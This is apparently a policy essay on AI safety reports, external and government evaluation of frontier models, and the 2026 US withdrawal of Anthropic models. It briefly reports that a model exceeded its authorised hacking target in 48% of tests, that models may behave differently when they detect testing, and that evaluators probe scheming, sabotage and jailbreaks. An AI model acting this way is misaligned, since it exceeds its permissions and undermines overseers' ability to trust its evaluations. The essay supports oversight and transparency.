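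One reason to publish the safety report on launch day is that customers need it to decide whether to use the model. A firm considering whether to let an AI agent into its computer systems, for example, wants to know how often the agent exceeds its instructions. At the GPT-6 Astra launch, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorised target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also said it was adding monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers let the model use tools. A cautious firm might have waited for Astra because of the test result, or asked its lawyers about the monitoring. If OpenAI had published this information a month later, the firm would already have made its decision.

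Outside critics also need time, and they can't start reviewing a safety report until it is published. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long review of the GPT-6.2 card, appeared on 21 November, four days after the launch. If OpenAI had published the card 30 days after the launch, a review written at the same speed would have appeared on 21 December.

Publishing the report at release also gives some evidence that testing came first, because a developer cannot describe results it does not yet have unless it invents them. Google's critics in 2025 mainly wanted this evidence. But a developer may still have rushed the tests or run them on an older version of the model. Readers could check both points if developers gave the start and end dates of each major test and named the version tested, which would take almost no extra work.

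Stein-Perlman, the critic of the parliamentarians' letter, prefers a deadline of up to a month after external deployment. He expects a launch-day deadline to make companies rush their evaluations and to make safety staff "prioritize poorly". For example, a team might find an odd result in a test for deception in the last week before a launch. If the report were legally due at launch, the team might put off investigating the result to finish the chapter on health advice, but with another month it could do both.

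Yet the rush comes from the launch date, which the company chooses and can postpone if the evaluations are not ready. Stein-Perlman could reply that companies under competitive pressure will not postpone a launch for a report, and he may well be right. If so, the public has even more reason to learn on launch day that a company did not wait for its main safety results. His proposal makes more sense for the parts of a report that do not affect the decision to release.

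The pace of launches in 2026 also weakens the case for a month's delay. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's newest flagship after 75 days. If GPT-6 Astra's card had appeared 30 days late, users would have gone without it for 40% of that time. If the GPT-6.1 Terra addendum had appeared 30 days later than it did, it would have come out on 25 November, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2. When a company replaces its models this quickly, a month's delay means that outsiders are often still reading about one model when they are already using its successor.

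That same pace lends some support to his worry about staff, though publication dates alone don't show whether anyone had to rush. OpenAI published five safety documents in the 75 days from 3 September to 17 November, including two within four days in October. Those two were addenda, which are meant to be shorter than a full card because they build on an earlier one. An addendum is a reasonable way to handle frequent releases if the new model does resemble the old one.

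#### Testing at fixed intervals

Another proposal from the same discussion would let a company evaluate its most powerful model at least every four months instead of testing each release. Safety staff could plan their work, and small updates would not require much paperwork. The company would also have no reason to rush a test or to argue about whether a preview counts as deployment.

OpenAI's releases in 2026 show the weakness of testing only released models on fixed dates. Suppose the company had tested this way on 1 January, 1 May and 1 September. GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity, came out on 3 September, two days after the last round. The next round would have been on 1 January 2027, 120 days after the release. By then GPT-6.2 Astra would have replaced it as the stronger model, so GPT-6 Astra would never have been tested in a scheduled round.

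The proposal looks much better if "most powerful" includes models that only the company's staff can use. OpenAI would then have had to test Astra on 1 September, before it reached any customer. Fixed intervals would also cover the months of internal use before a release, while a report tied to deployment comes too late for them.

A second difficulty would remain, because the most powerful model overall is not always the most dangerous in every field. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a specialised life sciences model that OpenAI offers to approved users. OpenAI's report on it includes tests of laboratory troubleshooting, virology and predictions about proteins. A company that tested only its strongest general model every four months could miss an increase in biological ability in such a model.

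Developers can combine the two schedules. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported new tests of the model's abilities and safeguards, but referred readers to a separate Risk Report from August 2026 for its overall view that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. This works well when the overall argument changes more slowly than the models' abilities. But a new model can undermine the older argument, so a developer that relies on an earlier report should explain why it still applies. The EU's Code combines a report at launch with updates every six months for much the same reason.

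A sensible public deadline would also split the report in two. On launch day, the developer would publish the results it relied on when it decided to release the model, with the test dates and the version tested. It would already have these results, so writing them up should take days at most. The remaining chapters and fuller methods could follow within 15 business days, the period the EU allows for its confidential report. That would give the overworked evaluators Stein-Perlman describes about three weeks, compared with the month he wants for them. Developers of models with downloadable weights should not get the extra time, at least for anything that bears on severe misuse, because they can no longer act on what readers find in the report once people have copied the weights.

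## Testing by independent evaluators and how it is disclosed

The statement "External experts tested this model" can describe very different arrangements. The experts may have spent four months inside the company reading its training records, or two days typing questions into a nearly finished chatbot. Readers need to know what the evaluator and the developer agreed to before they can tell a thorough evaluation from a token one.

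### How an outside evaluation works

The developer normally chooses the evaluator and may also have a say over individual testers. OpenAI must approve each person that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sends to its offices, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anthropic has moved some influence over outside review away from its managers. In April 2026 it gave its independent governance body a bigger role, according to the briefing site Signal and Syntax.

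The developer and evaluator then agree on payment. An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it tests has a reason to please them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic does not pay METR and that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. METR's money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as UK AISI. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI either. Developers do usually cover the cost of running the models, which is hard to avoid when the models are on the developer's own computers.

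Next, the developer decides which version of the model to hand over. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers of its o3 model both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. Results from an early checkpoint may not apply to the model that customers get, but testing only the final version comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that final tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

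The length of a test matters most when the evaluators find nothing, because they may have run out of time. If they do find a dangerous ability, the finding stands however short the test was. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and a team has a 5% chance of finding it on each working day. The team has a 14% chance of finding it within three days, 64% within 20 days and 95% within 60 days, so a clean result after three days is almost no evidence that the flaw is absent.

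Evaluators also need information they can't get by questioning the model, such as training records, the model's private written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), results from the company's own tests, and conversations with staff. For one review of Anthropic's risk claims, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Someone with only the public version could not have checked whether the missing passages mattered.

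The developer usually reads the evaluator's draft before anyone else. It may correct mistakes, remove confidential details or ask for a delay. Removing details need not distort a report. When readers asked about METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the deletions: details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. He said none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. After the edits, the findings may appear in the evaluator's own report or in a few sentences of the developer's safety report, or they may not be published at all.

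A reader who wants to judge a claim of external testing therefore needs to know:

1. who the evaluator was and who paid it;
2. which version it tested, and with which safeguards switched on;
3. when the test began and ended;
4. what the evaluator could see besides the model's answers;
5. who could edit or delay the findings, and whether anyone did;
6. where to read the findings in the evaluator's own words.

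If a developer will provide only one of these, the last is the most useful, because a careful evaluator's report should contain most of the others.

### What the laws and the EU Code require

Very little of this is compulsory in the United States. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in its assessments of catastrophic risk, and New York's RAISE Act has the same requirement. As with the Seoul commitments, a developer can comply without using any outside evaluators, as long as it says so. A developer that did use them could probably write that "two external organisations tested the model for biological and cyber risks" without naming either.

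A second California provision, which could matter more, requires a large developer's safety framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The state can enforce what a framework promises, so a company that committed to have an outside organisation test every new flagship model for at least four weeks would have to do so, while one that committed to consult outsiders "where appropriate" would have almost no obligation.

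The California law also limits what a developer can cut from the documents it publishes. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules cover only the developer's own documents. If a developer asks METR or Apollo to delete a paragraph from the evaluator's own report, what each side may do depends on their contract.

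The EU AI Office's Code of Practice goes much further for its signatories, which must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the independent testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already dealt with, or if an early search found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and adequate security. The Code's figure of at least 20 business days for most evaluations applies to both outside and internal teams.

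The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is reasonable, because few organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and several developers may want the same one at the same time. But a developer that barely searched could also claim the exception. To address this, the Code requires the developer to explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report, or justify having none, and the AI Office can then ask how thoroughly it searched.

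The Model Report is confidential, so the public usually can't see it. A developer could commission a month of rigorous outside testing to satisfy the Code, describe it fully to the AI Office, and publish only the single sentence that California requires.

### What outsiders examined at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Evaluators' own accounts from 2026 give a fuller picture than the law requires. The table covers one example for each of three developers.

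| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A section of the February 2026 Risk Report | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its most capable internal models |
| Evaluator | METR | METR and Apollo Research | METR |
| Dates | Review published 8 May | METR's evaluation dated 26 June; Apollo's findings in the system card of 9 July | Assessment from 16 February to 16 March |
| Access | Additional non-public documents | For Apollo, pre-release checkpoints as well | The models and their raw chains of thought |
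| Question | Does the evidence show that the risk from automated research is very low? | For Apollo, does the model deceive, scheme or commit sabotage? | Could AI agents working inside the company act against its wishes? |

The Google column comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covered Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The report named the evaluator and gave exact dates, a clear improvement on the disclosure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which left the testers unnamed. But METR was studying how Google used models internally, so a customer could not learn from the report whether an outsider had tested a particular Gemini model before its release.

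Outside evaluators tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. METR dated its evaluation 13 days before the release, so people waiting for access could read it first. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with earlier checkpoints of the same model. Comparing checkpoints can show whether a bad tendency grew during training, which testing only the final version cannot.

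The Anthropic review shows best why readers need the evaluator's own words. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

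METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A developer in this position could truthfully write in a California transparency report that "METR reviewed our assessment and agreed that the risk was very low". Readers would believe that METR had endorsed the company's reasoning, when it had rejected much of it.

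### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks.

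METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face.

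The first large study from METR's time at Anthropic came out on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

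No outsider could have made this estimate from public documents. But readers have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since a safety evaluator should not give every competitor a recipe for speeding up AI research. The redactions also prevent other researchers from checking whether METR drew the right conclusion from evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

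For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The work began in August, so it may have run on older terms. If METR's next report has far fewer gaps, that would suggest the October terms made a difference.

METR kept the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It used that right fully, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under a weaker agreement, readers would have seen a confident estimate with a little support and no sign that most of the evidence was missing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR's access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models had some restrictions.

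On the same day, METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the models the company had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report and a great deal of other internal data.

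### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, for four outside organisations to work inside the company. Apollo is looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. Transluce is reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

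Apollo Research has the largest outside testing role for which staffing and length are public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is about what models have already done inside the company, so outsiders could not test it by questioning a finished model.

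The terms are tighter than those METR has at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
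| Special limits | None announced on talking to staff | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo proves it independently | Cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publishing what it learns from staff at OpenAI. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weekends. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally attested to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to find in a log.

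The limit on Transluce is more troubling. Its staff will examine at least one internal-only model, but the public report can cover only released ones, so the public will not read about the worst behaviour if it appears in the internal model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the management, will get the full, unredacted findings. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. If it starts on 7 December, it will have 28 working days, excluding Christmas Day and New Year's Day. That is longer than the EU's guideline for a single evaluation, but Transluce has a whole set of evaluations to review.

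OpenAI should not count Goodfire as an independent check, because helping a company build a model is a different job from judging the company. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this resembled contract work, and he cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it wants to stay separate.

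Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter nervous employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

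The critics are right that Altman has not yet kept his September promise. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had plausibly met a weaker pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Altman could still keep his promise in a later phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

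### Access that the developer can withdraw

All of these evaluators work at the developer's invitation. In September, before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check. He argued that METR had too few staff, that they were too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it granted. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

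METR has publicly criticized Anthropic while relying on it for access. In May it said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it said that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. But in both cases METR agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without changing its plans for the model. METR would face a harder test if it found, a week before a launch worth billions of dollars, that a model was too dangerous to release. Nobody yet knows whether METR would publish that finding promptly, or whether Anthropic would invite it back.

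The bank comparison is weakest here because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners over a report it dislikes, whereas an AI company can let a voluntary agreement lapse. The four companies in METR's exercise could even have withdrawn partway through. Evaluators who want to be invited again may soften their wording or avoid subjects the company finds awkward, and readers would have trouble noticing either.

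Evaluators can make some of this pressure public. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A company that refuses a reasonable request then damages its reputation. This helps only while the agreement lasts, because an evaluator stops requesting access once its contract ends.

Access also does not guarantee good tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests are hard to repeat when the evidence is secret and the tested checkpoint stays on the developer's premises. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the most important tests without publishing anything confidential. OpenAI has four organisations on its premises but has given them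 mostly separate subjects, so for now each finding will rest largely on one team's judgement.

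## Testing by governments and how it is disclosed

Government testers in Britain and the United States depend on the developer's agreement, as METR and Apollo do. A company that dislikes what METR or Apollo publishes can let their agreement lapse, though it cannot drop a government so easily. Only the EU gives its officials a legal right to examine a frontier model. The US has no comparable law, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to force two models off the market.

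### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The British government created UK AISI in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator. No law obliges a developer to give the institute a model or to delay a release until its testing is finished, so Google could lawfully wait until after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to give it access. Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. TIME reported that by February 2025, when Kyle was technology secretary, the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI as it tried to align with the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

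Some developers cooperate earlier. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of its Mythos 5 model, UK AISI and the US government spent weeks helping to attack its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Private organisations and Anthropic's own staff also took part, and the testing took thousands of hours in total. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic gave only the combined total, so readers can't tell how many of those hours UK AISI contributed.

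CAISI works in much the same way. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Under these agreements CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not name those models or explain who decides whether a result becomes public.

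The two institutes have sometimes published detailed results. In December 2024, after OpenAI had released o1, they published a joint evaluation of the model based on tests they had run before the release. The American team gave o1 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, while the best older model in the comparison solved 35%.

CAISI does not need a developer's agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek after running them on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Because CAISI needs an agreement to test an unreleased American model, the public may learn more from it about foreign models than about the American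 ones it examines most closely.

### The AI Office's legal powers

The EU's AI Office can examine a model without an invitation from its developer. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to provide documents and other information about a model. National authorities can ask the office to request information on their behalf, according to the European Commission. If the information isn't enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Officials can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code.

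Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses can face a fine.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreement with the developer | Agreement with the developer | AI Act |
| Power to compel access | None | None | Yes |
| Power over releases | None | None of its own, though its parent department controls exports | No approval before launch, but the Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal |
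| Freedom to publish | Greatest for models it can obtain by itself | Greatest for models it can obtain by itself | Limited by duties to protect trade secrets |

Despite these powers, a developer may put a model on the EU market without a government test or the Commission's approval, and the AI Office may at first have only the interim version of the Model Report. An evaluation under Article 92 would probably start later, after officials had found something worrying in the documents or the news.

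Enforcement began in August 2026, but the Commission does not have to announce its requests for information, and companies have little reason to disclose that they have received one. Outsiders may therefore not hear about the first uses of these powers.

### The US executive order of June 2026

American policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the following steps:

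1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

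Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though they are often described simply as the period before release. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March and used the whole period, its partners would get the model on 31 March. If they then had exclusive access for two weeks, everyone else would get it on 14 April.

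In California, the exception for evaluation would probably cover the government's 30 days, but the partners' use would probably count as deployment, so the public transparency report would be due on 31 March. That report would not have to include any of the government's findings.

The order also covers only some dangerous capabilities. Officials set the threshold by a model's hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework.

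Trump added that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. That clause stops officials from using the section to create a licence, but a later clause expressly preserves the powers they already had under other laws. Another prevents companies from suing to enforce the order. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model ten days later without contradicting the order's text, even if companies had understood "voluntary" to rule that out.

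### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. As Anthropic described it, the wording would also have covered the British testers at UK AISI. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

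The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable, essentially by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. When Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, it found only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find without a jailbreak. An administration official gave Axios a different account, 9to5Mac reported, saying that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, which has weaker safeguards than Fable. Without a published finding, outsiders could not judge whether the government had discovered a serious problem or misunderstood a minor one.

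Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, almost no frontier model could stay on sale, because every company's safeguards have weaknesses of that kind. This argument is strong if Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, but would be weaker if the government knew of a worse one and had not shared it.

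In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, 19 days after withdrawing them. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A shared scale would help in disputes like this one by letting a government state how serious a jailbreak was without publishing the method.

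### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI took a more cautious route and began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI used milder wording in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government". It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

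CAISI ran further tests during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, who stayed while officials decided what to do. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official objected to that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. By this account, OpenAI's tests and meetings were voluntary.

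### The framework that the White House withheld

Officials completed the framework around the end of July, close to the deadline in the order. On 4 August White House staff went over it with invited companies. The administration planned to show the details only to participating firms, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A company deciding whether to build a frontier model might therefore not know what the government would expect of it.

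Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the records that month under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, as it explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It supported rigorous safety testing of frontier models but objected to a process that Congress had not authorised and the public could not see. Later in September it narrowed its request to four subjects, including the framework's text, the legal authority for it and the identity of the trusted partners.

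The government answered on 30 October by withholding everything it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. It did so despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But it did have to list the records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) described the list:

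- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record the government cited on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners whom officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September.

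### Whether the United States now licenses models

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks these events amount to a licensing system. In the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created a licence, but a company that had watched the government shut down Anthropic's models could not treat the next request as optional. His October article for Lawfare, a legal publication, uses the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in its title and lists several things the government has yet to explain, including which models the framework covers (Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*).

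Some outside the left share Conner's view. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, published a similar judgement on 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). When Trump signed the order, its contributor had predicted that the testing programme would be voluntary only in name, and took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

A licence normally requires permission and penalises those who go ahead without it. The government is right that no statute or published rule required either company to seek permission, and Anthropic had released Fable even though the administration had tried to stop it. But Anthropic then lost 19 days of sales, and OpenAI accepted a delay that it openly disliked. The messages about trusted partners are even harder to reconcile with the White House's position. If companies alone decided how widely to release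 a model, officials would have had no reason to approve the recipients.

Conner's description therefore fits the summer of 2026 better than the government's does. Whether it also fits later models is less certain. The last listed message dates from September, and only the government and the companies know whether a company could now decline a request without suffering for it.

The legal basis for the penalty is also doubtful. Just Security argued that officials would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress before they could demand a licence for every new model. Officials used export law instead, which covers sending technology abroad and, in some cases, sharing it with a foreigner inside the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether those rules extend to letting someone query a model, since the answers do not exist until the person asks. The Commerce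 Department might have done better to put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode did not settle the question.

Some critics wanted a stronger system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the government built the most difficult part of mandatory review, a benchmark for recognising a dangerous model, and then ruled out making the review mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome the worst version of licensing because officials acted arbitrarily and after the release. Conner, too, would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model if the government disclosed the decision and the company could challenge it in court. Conner,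 Anthropic and Transformer all accept that a government should sometimes be able to block a model, so much of the disagreement is about the rules and safeguards.

### Demis Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that would screen the most advanced models under known rules. He modelled it on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. AI companies would fund the body, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it. Most of its board would be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

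At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

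The second stage would be full licensing, and Hassabis was open about that. It would have clear advantages over what happened in June. A developer would know in advance who would test its model and for what, and a rival's complaint would not be enough to take the model off the market. Licensing would also cover biological risks, which the executive order's threshold leaves out.

Like FINRA, the AI body would be funded by the firms it supervises, but there would be fewer of them. If three or four companies supplied most of the money, each would have some influence over how hard the tests were, although an independent board should reduce it. The plan would also cover every frontier model, including foreign models and those with public weights. The body could keep a Chinese company from selling a model in America, but it could not easily stop Americans from downloading one that had failed the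 tests.

Dario Amodei has called for a government agency, more like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could itself block unsafe models. It would depend less on the industry's money than the body Hassabis proposed, but more on whichever administration was in office, which is a serious drawback after the events of June.

### What the public should learn about a government test

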